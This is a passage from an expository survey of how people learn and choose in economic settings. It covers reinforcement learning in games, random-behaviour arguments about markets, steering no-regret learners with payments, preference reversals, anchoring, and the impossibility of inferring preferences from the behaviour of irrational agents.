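The model reproduced most of this pattern. Roth and Erev based the simulated players' initial behaviour on the choices people had made in the first two rounds, then let reinforcement change it. Simulated bids in the market game moved rapidly toward the top price. In the ultimatum game, the most common demand usually rose to 6 out of 10 within about four rounds when the simulation started from Israeli choices. It usually stayed at 5, even after 1,000 rounds, when the simulation started from Slovenian choices. The fit was poorer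 for Japan, where most simulations had not moved by the tenth round although the real players had.

Play changes slowly in the ultimatum game because of the difference in rewards, the other factor in the learning formula. A responder who accepts 1 token out of 10 gets only 1 more than one who rejects it. A proposer whose demand for 9 is rejected gets 5 less than one whose demand for 5 is accepted. Proposers therefore give up high demands before responders learn to accept them.

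The simulations also show that losing variation can leave a player stuck with a worse choice. In one version, any option whose probability fell below 1% was permanently removed, and one simulated proposer settled on demanding 6 although the responder would very probably have accepted 8. Letting players try neighbouring demands made little difference by itself. When players also gradually forgot old payoffs, so that new ones kept their influence, the most common demand after 100,000 rounds was 8 or 9 in 92 of 100 simulations, compared with 22 of 100 in the version that removed rare options. These higher demands are better for the proposer but not for the responder, and no human player has had that much practice.

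Erev and Roth (1998) ran a broader test in *Predicting How People Play Games*. They gathered all the experiments they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium requires players to mix their choices, as in the coin game between Ann and Ben. A reinforcement model with one adjustable parameter predicted play better than equilibrium did. But earlier researchers had not picked their games at random, so the comparison could not show how well either theory does on a typical game.

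Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, drew 40 games at random and had each pair of people play one game 500 times for 4 cents a win. They fitted the learning models to 30 of the games and tested them on the other 10. They scored each model by how many pairs one would have to watch before those pairs' average play predicted a new pair's choices as well as the model did. For the first 100 rounds, the score was about 37 pairs for reinforcement learning and less than one for equilibrium. For the last 100 rounds, it was about 13 for reinforcement learning and 1.4 for equilibrium. The reinforcement model had no information about the new games except their rules and payoffs.

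These figures partly reflect how much pairs differ from each other, since a few pairs are a poor guide to the rest when every pair plays differently. The model in this test also uses the noisy-rational formula to turn propensities into choices, but with a running average of past payoffs instead of fixed values. Its success is therefore evidence against fixed values more than against the formula.

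It is also weaker evidence that people lack foresight. In the best model for the last 100 rounds, players also take account of what the option they rejected would have paid. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, estimated that people give such forgone payoffs about half the weight of payoffs they receive. Based on the data, they generally rejected pure reinforcement, which sets that weight at zero.

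In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter asked players to predict their opponents' choices and paid them for accuracy. A model based on these stated beliefs predicted players' own choices, and how those choices changed from round to round, far better than the Erev–Roth reinforcement model. Asking for forecasts may have made players think ahead, but people who can form expectations evidently use them, and reinforcement is best understood as a good approximation to their average behaviour.

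### Rewarding variation itself

If learning reduces variation, a learner that could produce more of it when needed would have an advantage. Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer (1985), in *Variability Is an Operant*, found that pigeons can learn to vary their behaviour for a reward. On each trial, a bird made eight pecks across two keys, which allows 256 different sequences. In the most demanding condition, it got food only if its sequence differed from each of its previous 50. Choosing a key at random for each peck would succeed on about 82% of trials. The pigeons succeeded less often than that, but still on most trials.

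Reward controlled how much the pigeons varied their pecking, as it controls other behaviour. When the researchers gave birds food just as often but regardless of what they pecked, their sequences became much more repetitive, which ruled out the possibility that occasional food alone makes pigeons erratic. Pigeons also learned to vary their sequences when the keys were one colour and to repeat a fixed sequence when the keys were another.

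Small, unintended variations can serve the same purpose, even when they look like leftover error in a finished skill. Adult Bengalese finches sing a highly fixed song, but the pitch of each syllable varies slightly between performances. In *Performance variability enables adaptive plasticity of 'crystallized' adult birdsong*, Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard (2007) used a computer to detect one syllable and play a burst of loud static whenever its pitch fell on the wrong side of a threshold. The birds shifted the pitch of that syllable to avoid the static and left the rest of the song largely unchanged.

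The evidence for people is less consistent. According to *Modulating the Structure of Motor Variability for Skill Learning*, variation should help early in training because someone who tries a wider range of movements is more likely to find one that works, which reward can then strengthen. Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal structure of motor variability is dynamically regulated and predicts motor learning ability*, found that people learned faster if, before training, their arm movements varied more in the respect that the task required them to change. This held both when they were rewarded for tracing a particular path and when they adapted to a force that pushed the arm off course. Training also changed the pattern of their variability to suit the task.

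*The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning* challenged the general claim. In its model of motor adaptation, variability can speed learning up or slow it down, and its experiments found both effects. A pooled analysis of published experiments found no overall relationship between how much people's movements varied and how fast they learned.

Another difficulty is that highly variable people often start out worse and so have more room to improve, as *The online and offline effects of changing movement timing variability during training* points out. To avoid this problem, the experimenters told some people to vary the timing of a sequence of finger movements. Those people improved relatively little, but the instruction may also have changed the task itself.

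The conflict may depend partly on what learners can see. Someone who sees a dart land two inches to the left can aim further right without trying other directions at random, and unsteady throws only make the correction harder to judge. A blindfolded thrower who hears only a score has to try different throws to learn which direction is better. The commuter is closer to the blindfolded thrower, because she learns very little from a morning in the car about how the bus ride would have gone.

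## The view that well-designed rules and payments need little rationality

A commuter who learns by reinforcement may stop trying the bus before she finds out it is better. Some economists think such failures matter less than they seem to, because budgets, market rules and payments can produce order even among people who choose at random.

### Random travellers and random shoppers

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict that traffic will last only there, although no traveller planned it. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too without anyone changing route, because the travellers stranded on that road can now drive on.

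In this analogy, petrol stands for profit. A firm with positive profits survives whether its owner reasoned well or was lucky, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors. Suppose wages rise and every owner says in a survey that he has kept the same number of workers. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine now have lower costs than the others and survive more often, so the average firm comes to use less labour. An economist who predicted this would be right about the average, even though no owner had cut back.

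For the same reason, long survival is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

Alchian accepted that firms also imitate successful rivals and experiment, but he doubted that a single firm could find its best course by trial and error. The firm would have to compare its trials, which it can't do if conditions change between them. Each small improvement would also have to lead toward the best position. He compared the firm to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can climb the mound. In his account, good actions emerge because many people try different things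 at once, whereas the learners in the previous section improved by varying their own behaviour.

This kind of selection works only if failure has drastic consequences. A commuter who takes the slower road every day arrives late, but she can still set out the next morning.

The economist Gary Becker pointed to a milder constraint in "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" (1962), which is that people can't spend more than they have. He imagined shoppers who pick a random point on their budget line, the set of all combinations of goods that exactly use up their income. A shopper who spends a share s of her income on one good buys s × income / price. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average share is one half, so

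average purchase = income / (2 × price)

A shopper with an income of 60 chooses at random how many units of a good to buy. At a price of 3, she can buy at most 20 units and buys 10 on average. If the price rises to 4, she can buy at most 15 and buys 7.5 on average. Her average purchase falls because she can no longer afford the largest quantities, even though she hasn't decided to economise.

Individual shoppers can still buy more when the price rises. If each picks a new random point after the rise, 37.5% of them do. Peck (2018) describes a spreadsheet exercise in which students can see that some individuals' demand doesn't slope downward, but the market's does if there are enough participants. For 100 shoppers with these incomes and prices, the average purchase falls by 2.5 units, give or take about 0.7. For ten shoppers, the margin is about 2.3, so the average could easily rise.

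Part of the fall occurs because the price rise makes shoppers poorer. We can remove that effect by giving them enough money to afford the old average combination of 10 units and 30 spent on other things. That combination now costs 70, and with an income of 70 they buy 8.75 units on average, still fewer than 10.

The shares need not be equally likely. Peck (2006) shows that shoppers who spend an average share *a* of their income on a good will buy *a* × income / price of it on average, the same as a consistent shopper who always spends that share. But Becker's result depends on a particular kind of randomness, in which the price doesn't affect how people divide their income. If the average share rose from 50% to 70% as the price rose from 3 to 4, average purchases would rise from 10 to 10.5.

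Becker also considered shoppers who stick to their habits. Heslop (2014) explains that when such shoppers can no longer afford their old combination of goods, they move to the nearest point on the new budget line. If other goods cost 1 each, someone who used to buy 10 units of one good and 30 units of other goods cuts back to about 7.6 units of the first.

Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational" (quoted in Sundstrom, 2014). Sundstrom warns that this holds for the slope of demand but may not hold for efficiency. A shopper who chooses at random spends half her income on a good, on average, even if she dislikes it, so customers can fare badly in a predictable market.

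The result also weakens a common defence of rational choice theory, that people's demand looks as if they were rational. Random shoppers would produce demand of the same shape, so the shape can't show that people are rational. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* concludes that the defence is weak and surveys six experiments that used Becker's random shoppers as the alternative to rational choice.

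### Who sets the price

The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker's argument still depended on rationality. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, explains that Becker's shoppers take prices as given. If shops sell out at a price of 3, it seems that someone has to notice the shortage and offer or ask for more before the price can rise to 4. Becker replied and Kirzner responded, but neither persuaded the other. A defender of Becker could say that budgets also limit sellers, and that bad prices disappear because a seller who keeps asking a price nobody will pay eventually runs out of money. This still doesn't explain why anyone would try a better price.

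In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had computer programs trade by naming random prices between 1 and 200. The market was a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and two traders make a deal whenever a bid meets an ask. Each buyer had a value for each unit, and each seller had a cost. One type of program could name any price in the range. The other type also chose at random, but a rule stopped buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking less than their cost.

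Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the total gain from trade divided by the largest gain possible. Random traders under the no-loss rule were nearly 100% efficient, about the same as human traders in the same markets. Efficiency was lower without the rule, and prices never settled.

A small market shows why the rule makes such a difference. Two buyers value a unit at $10 and $4, and two sellers have costs of $2 and $9. The best outcome is a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $2 seller, for a gain of $8. Suppose the traders meet in random pairs and name random prices up to $12 until no more trades are possible.

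- Without the rule, everyone eventually trades. The buyers' values add up to $14 and the sellers' costs to $11, so the total gain is always $3, or 38% of the maximum.
- With the rule, the $4 buyer and the $9 seller can never trade with each other. The best pair trades first about 83% of the time, because their acceptable prices overlap most, and the market then stops at a gain of $8. Otherwise both buyers trade and the gain is $3. Average efficiency is about 89%.

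The rule against trading at a loss prevents every trade that would destroy value, and the random search usually finds the most valuable trade first. But the rule also replaces some of the reasoning people would otherwise have to do, because a human buyer has to know what a unit is worth to her before she can obey it.

Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten criticised a different part of the result in *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997). They showed that random traders' average price is close to the competitive price when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, but can be far from it otherwise. Suppose 20 sellers each have a cost of 100 and 10 buyers each value a unit at 150. Half the sellers can't find a customer, so competition should push the price down to about 100. If random traders who obey the no-loss rule meet in pairs and trade at the midpoint of their bid and ask, the average price is about 125.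 Every buyer still gets a unit and every trade produces a gain of 50, so efficiency is 100%, but buyers pay much more than the competitive price. Cliff and Bruten found that traders who adjusted their profit margins by a simple learning rule came closer to competitive prices.

### Learning without regret

Incentives can change people's behaviour only if people respond to payoffs, at least slowly. A bonus has no effect on a trader who names prices at random. Much of the recent theory assumes that people are no-regret learners, meaning that their average shortfall against the best single fixed action in hindsight goes to zero over time. Suppose a commuter can drive or take the bus, and her journeys over 100 mornings were worth $55 to her in total. Taking the bus every day would have been worth $60, and driving every day $50. Her total regret is $5, an average of 5 cents a morning.

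Having no regret is a low standard in one respect. Suppose the bus is worth $1 on odd days and nothing on even days, and the car is the reverse. Always taking the same one averages 50 cents a morning. Someone who tosses a coin every day also averages 50 cents, so in the long run she has no regret, even though she could get $1 every morning if she spotted the pattern.

A well-known method for keeping regret low is called multiplicative weights:

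P(option) is proportional to exp(η × total payoff the option would have given so far)

This is the noisy-rational model with past totals in place of fixed values and a learning rate, η, in place of β. If payoffs lie between 0 and $1, someone who chooses between two options on each of T mornings, using a suitable η, has regret of at most √(T × ln 2) dollars. That is about 8 cents a morning over 100 mornings and less than 1 cent a morning over 10,000. The limit holds even if an opponent picks the payoffs to make her do badly, and she doesn't need to know how the payoffs arise. Other methods use only the payoff of the option she chose, but she has to keep trying both options.

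The linear learning rule can fail this test, because a commuter who permanently settles on the worse option falls short by the same amount every morning.

### Payments that fade away

Two neighbours can share a ride to work or drive separately. If both turn up at the meeting point, the journey is worth $1 to each. A neighbour who waits there alone gets nothing, and one who drives gets 50 cents whatever the other does. Both sharing and both driving are equilibria, because in either case neither neighbour would gain by changing alone. If each thinks the other will turn up less than half the time, driving looks better, and they may never discover that they could both have $1.

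Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, ask whether an outsider can move such learners to a chosen equilibrium cheaply. The outsider knows the game and how much regret the players may have, and sees what they do in each round, but doesn't know how they make their decisions. She can pay the players but can't take money from them. She succeeds if, over time, the share of rounds spent at the chosen equilibrium approaches 100% and the average payment per round approaches zero.

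In the neighbours' game, she can promise 60 cents to anyone who waits alone:

| | Neighbour shares | Neighbour drives |
|---|---|---|
| You share | $1 | $0.60 (all of it from the payer) |
| You drive | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Sharing is now at least 10 cents better whatever the neighbour does, so each morning of driving adds at least 10 cents to a player's regret. If regret after T mornings is at most √T dollars, the calculation is as follows.

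1. After 10,000 mornings, each player's regret is at most $100, so each has driven at most 1,000 times, or on 10% of mornings.
2. The payer pays someone only when the other neighbour drives. Each player has therefore received at most 1,000 × $0.60 = $600, or 6 cents a morning.
3. After a million mornings, regret is at most $1,000. Each player has driven at most 10,000 times, or on 1% of mornings, and has received at most $6,000, or 0.6 cents a morning.

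The total payment can keep growing, but the average payment falls toward zero. The promise stays in force and costs nothing on mornings when both neighbours share.

A fixed total budget cannot guarantee success. Suppose the payer has $100 in total. To make driving unattractive while both neighbours drive, she has to offer one of them more than 50 cents for waiting alone. That neighbour could take the offer one morning and return to driving the next, and keep doing this until the money runs out, after fewer than 200 payments. Both can then drive for ever with almost no average regret. Real neighbours might discover sharing in the meantime, but the no-regret assumption doesn't guarantee that they ever will.

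The paper's general payment rule adds a small bonus for every round in which a player chooses the target action. The neighbours don't need it, since each would lose 50 cents by leaving the shared ride. In other games, a player may lose nothing by leaving the target, and only the bonus keeps her there. A larger bonus brings players to the target faster but costs more in every round. If the bonus is b, the upper bound on the average payment is about b + ε/b, where ε is proportional to the players' average regret. The bound is smallest when b is the square root of ε. If total regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, halving this smallest bound takes 16 times as many rounds.

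Games with several stages can be harder, because the payer may see only the moves players make and not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang, Farina and colleagues construct a game for n players in which everyone cooperating is the best equilibrium. To avoid still paying once everyone cooperates, the payer can reward cooperation only in situations that come up 1/n as often as those in which defecting is advantageous. The reward must therefore exceed n/2, so no fixed cap on single payments is high enough for every such game. Steering works if the cap can rise as the game goes on, but it is slower. Some targets require players to randomise, and the payer then has to send them recommendations as well as money.

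### When the payer doesn't know what people want

The payer had to know what driving was worth to the neighbours in order to promise them the right amount. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. The payer can't reliably learn a commuter's preferences by raising the payment for the bus until she switches and noting the amount, because earlier payoffs still influence a no-regret learner. If she has recently done better than either fixed choice would have, she can choose badly for a long time and still have no regret, so when she switches may reveal little about her preferences.

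Their solution is to keep moving money from whichever option she chooses more often to the other. Suppose driving is worth 70 cents to her and the bus 30 cents. The payer starts by offering $1 for either. She mostly drives, so the payer gradually lowers the payment for driving and raises the payment for the bus, and reverses direction if she starts to favour the bus. Over time, the payments average about 80 cents for driving and $1.20 for the bus, making each option worth about $1.50 to her. The 40-cent gap between the payments is how much more driving is worth to her. The payer never learns that driving itself is worth 70 cents, but doesn't need to, because only the difference affects her choices.

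This method measures strength of preference for any no-regret learner, whereas the log-odds in the noisy-rational model did so only if the observer assumed a particular form of noise. It is slow, because the number of rounds required grows with the square of the precision. If regret can be as high as √T dollars, finding a preference to within one cent takes at least 2,500 mornings, or about ten years of commuting. The payer in this example spends about a dollar each morning.

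When several people affect each other's payoffs, the payer studies them one at a time. She keeps the others' behaviour fixed by privately recommending actions to them and paying them well to follow the recommendations. She has to repeat this for every combination of the others' actions, and each additional person with two options doubles the number of combinations.

Once the payer knows everyone's preferences, she can choose the outcome that is worth the most to her after subtracting what she pays for it. In this version, the payments need not shrink to zero. In the long run, she does as well as she could have guaranteed had she known everyone's preferences from the start.

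### When nobody would stay at the target unpaid

The neighbours' payments could fade because sharing was already an equilibrium. Suppose driving is worth $1.20 instead of 50 cents. A neighbour can guarantee herself $1.20 a morning by driving every day, so a no-regret learner must average at least about that much in the long run. Sharing gives her at most $1 plus any payment, so she can end up sharing nearly every morning only if the payments average about 20 cents or more for as long as the arrangement lasts.

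Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, reach a similar conclusion about two investors who don't know whether conditions are good or bad. Investing together pays off in good conditions but may lose money in bad ones. An outsider who knows the conditions wants both to invest every time, and can send them public signals and money. In some such games, neither signals alone nor signals with vanishing payments are enough. A constant payment larger than the loss in bad conditions works, because investing is then better whatever happens. Signals sent before play begins can speed up the steering by giving the investors a better starting point.

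The payments have to be permanent only if the payer cannot charge anyone. If the city fines each neighbour 25 cents for driving, driving is worth 95 cents and sharing is worth $1, so it becomes an equilibrium for both to share. The city can also promise $1 to anyone who waits alone, and once both share, no money changes hands. The neighbours are still worse off than when driving was worth $1.20 to each of them, so they now bear the cost of the change instead of the city.

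Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, allow taxes as well as payments, and people in their model choose amounts, such as how much electricity to use. Suppose a household would like 10 units and suffers inconvenience worth (x − 10)² / 2 dollars if it uses x. The planner wants it to use 8. She charges $2 for each unit above 8 and pays $2 for each unit below. The household then minimises

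(x − 10)² / 2 + 2 × (x − 8)

which is lowest at x = 8, where it neither pays nor receives anything. The right rate is the benefit the household would get from one more unit at the target. Since the planner doesn't know this at first, she alternates between trial rates, which reveal how people respond, and the rate that looks best so far. Her estimates become twice as accurate each time the number of rounds quadruples.

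The "no-regret" in this paper's title refers to the planner, whose average loss from not knowing people's preferences becomes negligible. The people in the model move straight to an equilibrium after each new rate, which is much more demanding than no-regret learning. The planner knows the general form of their costs, but not the numbers.

| | What the payer knows about preferences | How people respond | Is the target an equilibrium without payments? | Payments in the long run |
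|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Farina and colleagues | Everything | Any no-regret learning | Yes | Average falls to zero |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Nothing at first | Any no-regret learning | Not necessarily | Continue if the outcome is worth it |
| Yorulmaz and colleagues | Everything | No-regret learning | Not necessarily | Constant in some games |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | General form only | Straight to equilibrium | Not necessarily | Payments or taxes, as the planner chooses |

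### What the theorems assume about people

"Any no-regret learning" covers many ways of learning, but it leaves out much of the behaviour described so far. Someone who tosses a coin every morning will never respond to the payer's promise. A commuter whose choices follow the noisy-rational model with a fixed β does respond, but only partly. With β at 1 per dollar and a 10-cent advantage for sharing, she shares only 52% of the time. If her other choices are mistakes, she loses an average of almost 5 cents a morning indefinitely, so she isn't a no-regret learner.

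This greatly affects the cost of steering. Suppose both neighbours have a β of 1 per dollar and the payer promises 60 cents to anyone who waits alone. Their choices settle at a point where each turns up to share on 58% of mornings, so both turn up on only 34%. On many other mornings one of them waits alone. The payer spends an average of about 15 cents a morning on each neighbour, and these payments continue indefinitely unless mistakes become rarer with experience.

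Learning from experience also takes time. The neighbours' payments fell to at most 6 cents a morning after 10,000 mornings, which is about 40 years of working days. People may learn much faster than the theorems require, but the theorems don't guarantee it. An algorithm that bids in thousands of online auctions a day could complete 10,000 rounds within a week or two. Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested their method on simulated learners, so evidence about people has to come from trials.

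The theorems that begin with a fixed game also assume that preferences don't change and that a payment's only effect is to add to the value of an action. They don't cover a neighbour who enjoys sharing less once someone pays her for it, or one who drives because she resents the scheme.

The steering result requires only that the target be an equilibrium, so the target can be bad for the players. In the original game, two neighbours who already share a ride get $1 each. A payer who wants more cars on the road can promise 60 cents to either neighbour who drives while the other waits. Driving then earns $1.10 if the other neighbour waits and 50 cents if she drives, while waiting earns $1 if she waits and nothing if she drives. No-regret learners will end up driving nearly every morning for 50 cents each, and the payer's average cost will again fall to zero.

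## The view that errors are systematic and preferences unsettled

The payment schemes assume that sharing a ride is worth a definite amount to each neighbour, even if the payer has to discover that amount. Many psychologists doubt that people have such values before they are asked. Averaging a person's choices does not remove bias, and if she forms a value only when asked, the average depends as much on the question as on her.

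### Bets that people choose but price lower

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked students to compare pairs of bets such as this one:

- The safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. It is worth $3.95 on average.
- The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. It is worth $3.94 on average.

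In the first experiment, which used no real money, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each of six pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who values the safe bet more should choose it and also ask more for it.

| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
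| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students often chose the safe bet but then asked a higher price for the long shot, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted. This reversal was about 14 times as common as the opposite one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether noise alone could produce this pattern. Suppose each student truly prefers one bet in each pair but sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. Let p be the probability that the safe bet is the one truly preferred. Even if slips are more common in one task than in the other, the four percentages determine p:

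p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.085 + 0.459 − 0.425 − 0.031) ≈ 0.29

But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25. It reaches that value when p is one half, and the two reversals should then be equally common.

One version of the noise account comes closer to the observed results. If the students nearly always preferred the long shot but chose between the bets at random, 44% of responses would show the predicted reversal and 6% the opposite one. However, the students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high when their prices contradicted their choices, which counts against this explanation.

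The results of a smaller experiment, in which 14 students played the bets for money, are even harder to attribute to carelessness. The students made every choice and named every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Their final answers showed the predicted reversal 32% of the time and the opposite one 5% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550, so his prices for the long shot were noisy but always contradicted his choice.

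Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, usually too little, which inflates the price of a long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so people can compare the chances directly. In another experiment, with 49 pairs, a bigger gap between the prizes raised the long shot's relative price but didn't affect choices. The size of the possible losses affected only choices. Participants in that experiment gave buying prices instead of selling prices, and the predicted reversals fell to 27% of responses. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the work in Las Vegas and found reversals even for bets that lose money on average.

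This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn what people want by averaging. In the first experiment, students chose the safe bet 51% of the time, which implies that the two bets are about equally attractive. But they asked more for the long shot 88% of the time, which implies that it is much better. Collecting more data would make both answers more precise but would not make them agree.

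Someone could also exploit the gap. Suppose an experimenter sells the student in the interview the long shot for 550 points, his latest price. She then lets him swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buys that back for 400. He has agreed to every trade and is 150 points poorer, and she can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three only after hearing about this "money pump", and two refused. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not call the behaviour irrational, because a rough method of pricing saves effort and may cost little when nobody is trying to exploit it.

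### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argue that people often have no settled price for a thing, although once they have named one, their later prices look orderly.

They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. A random draw decided which answer could lead to a real purchase. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest offered $16. More than 95% of students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. The students agreed on how the products ranked, even though their offers rose with a meaningless number.

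Students may not know what a keyboard costs, so the next experiment used something with no market price. Ariely and colleagues played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. They asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Then everyone named the lowest payment they would accept to hear 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the sound, three times for each length. A computer drew a random price each time, and anyone who had asked for less heard the sound and received the computer's price, so people had a reason to answer honestly. Those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. The gap did not close over the nine rounds. Within each group, though, people asked for more to hear longer sounds, and the overall averages were 28, 49 and 66 cents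 for 10, 30 and 60 seconds.

Such orderly answers are weak evidence of underlying values, much as Becker's random shoppers produce a downward-sloping demand curve without having preferences. Once someone has asked for 50 cents to listen to 30 seconds of noise, she knows that she should ask for more for a full minute. If she remembers her earlier answers, she will also pass tests of transitivity, which check that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In another experiment, with 90 students and much longer sounds, the price depended heavily on which sound they priced first. Students asked for $5.16 to listen to ten minutes of noise if they priced it first, but $7.15 if they had already priced shorter sounds.

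Markets did not remove the effect. Groups of six to eight students bid against each other to be paid for listening to sounds, after considering either 10 cents or a dollar. Bids within each group drew closer together, but the groups did not converge on a common price. Students who had considered 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents a sound, while those who had considered a dollar earned 59 cents.

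The social security number had no detectable effect on where the 90 students ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk, which limits what these findings can prove. The students seem to have known how unpleasant the sound was compared with other things, but not how to put a dollar value on it. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec make the stronger claim that people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad even after trying it.

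Later experiments have weakened the case that arbitrary numbers affect how people value things. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*) used the same method and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (*On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, 2019) had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price for a bottle of wine. People whose rolls were above the median asked €6.07 for the bottle on average, and the rest asked €5.79, a difference that chance could easily explain. The same paper pools 19 studies and finds no effect when participants could see that the number was random, but a sizeable one when it was informative or might have looked so. In one earlier study, about a third of participants thought even their social security digits were informative.

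Other reviews broadly agree. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 estimates across many kinds of judgement, reports a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the anchor is a random number. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, found a moderate effect on prices across 53 studies, smaller than early reports suggested. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, repeated a different study that had reported a 31% increase in bids. They found an increase of 3.4%, with a margin of error that included zero. However, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that one well-known failure to replicate was entirely consistent with the original result.

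People therefore probably change their prices little in response to a number they know is random, but can change them a lot in response to one that seems informative. Relying on such a number may be sensible for wine, whose shop price matters to a buyer, but it is harder to defend for a noise the listener has just heard. According to Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, most researchers take the middle position that people construct preferences mainly when they are new to something. The commuter has taken the bus and the car many times and may well know how they compare. But if the city asks what she would pay to ride a tram it has not yet built, the prices on the questionnaire could shape her answer.

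### Telling wants from mistakes

To call a choice an error, an observer needs some idea of what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't supply it. They use three terms:

- A policy lists what a person does in every possible situation.
- A reward function states how much she values each action in each situation.
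- A planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. It contains all her skill, biases and habits.

An account of a person combines a planner with a reward function, and it fits if together they produce the policy she follows. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces her policy whatever the reward function is.

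Take a commuter who drives every day. At least three accounts fit her.

| Account | What she values | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent lover of driving | Car above bus | Takes the best option | Leaving her in the car |
| Perverse hater of driving | Bus above car | Takes the worst option | Getting her onto the bus |
| Indifferent creature of habit | Neither above the other | Drives whatever her values are | Nothing to do with travel |

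Experiments on her can't reveal which explanation of her behaviour is right. Suppose the city finds that she would take the bus for any payment above $3. She might love driving, value the car at $3 more than the bus, and like money. She might instead hate driving, value the bus at $3 more than the car, dislike money as much as the lover of driving likes it, and always pick whatever is worst for her. Or she might simply have a habit of driving unless the payment is above $3. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity remains even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

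The noisy-rational model has the same ambiguity. Because β only multiplies value, reversing the signs of both leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Requiring β to be zero or more removes the ambiguity, but this is an assumption about people that cannot be tested with any record of their choices.

A helper that acts on the wrong account can serve the person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

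Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

1. Anyone who has an account that fits can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
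2. A few instructions turn the policy into each of the accounts in the table. For the lover of driving, they assign a value of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest value. For the hater, they reverse both signs. For the creature of habit, they value everything at 0 and follow the policy.
3. These three accounts are therefore about as short as any account can be.
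4. A realistic account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, so it is probably longer.

The argument requires a programming language that can express these conversions briefly, because someone could always invent a language in which the realistic account is a single symbol. The fourth step is also a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a realistic account would need, such as why an arbitrary number affects the price of chocolate more than that of wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about which choices are rational, and that even one person's view can change from one occasion to another. But part of the problem remains even if the conjecture is false. Reversing the signs in a realistic account produces another of nearly the same length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its opposite.

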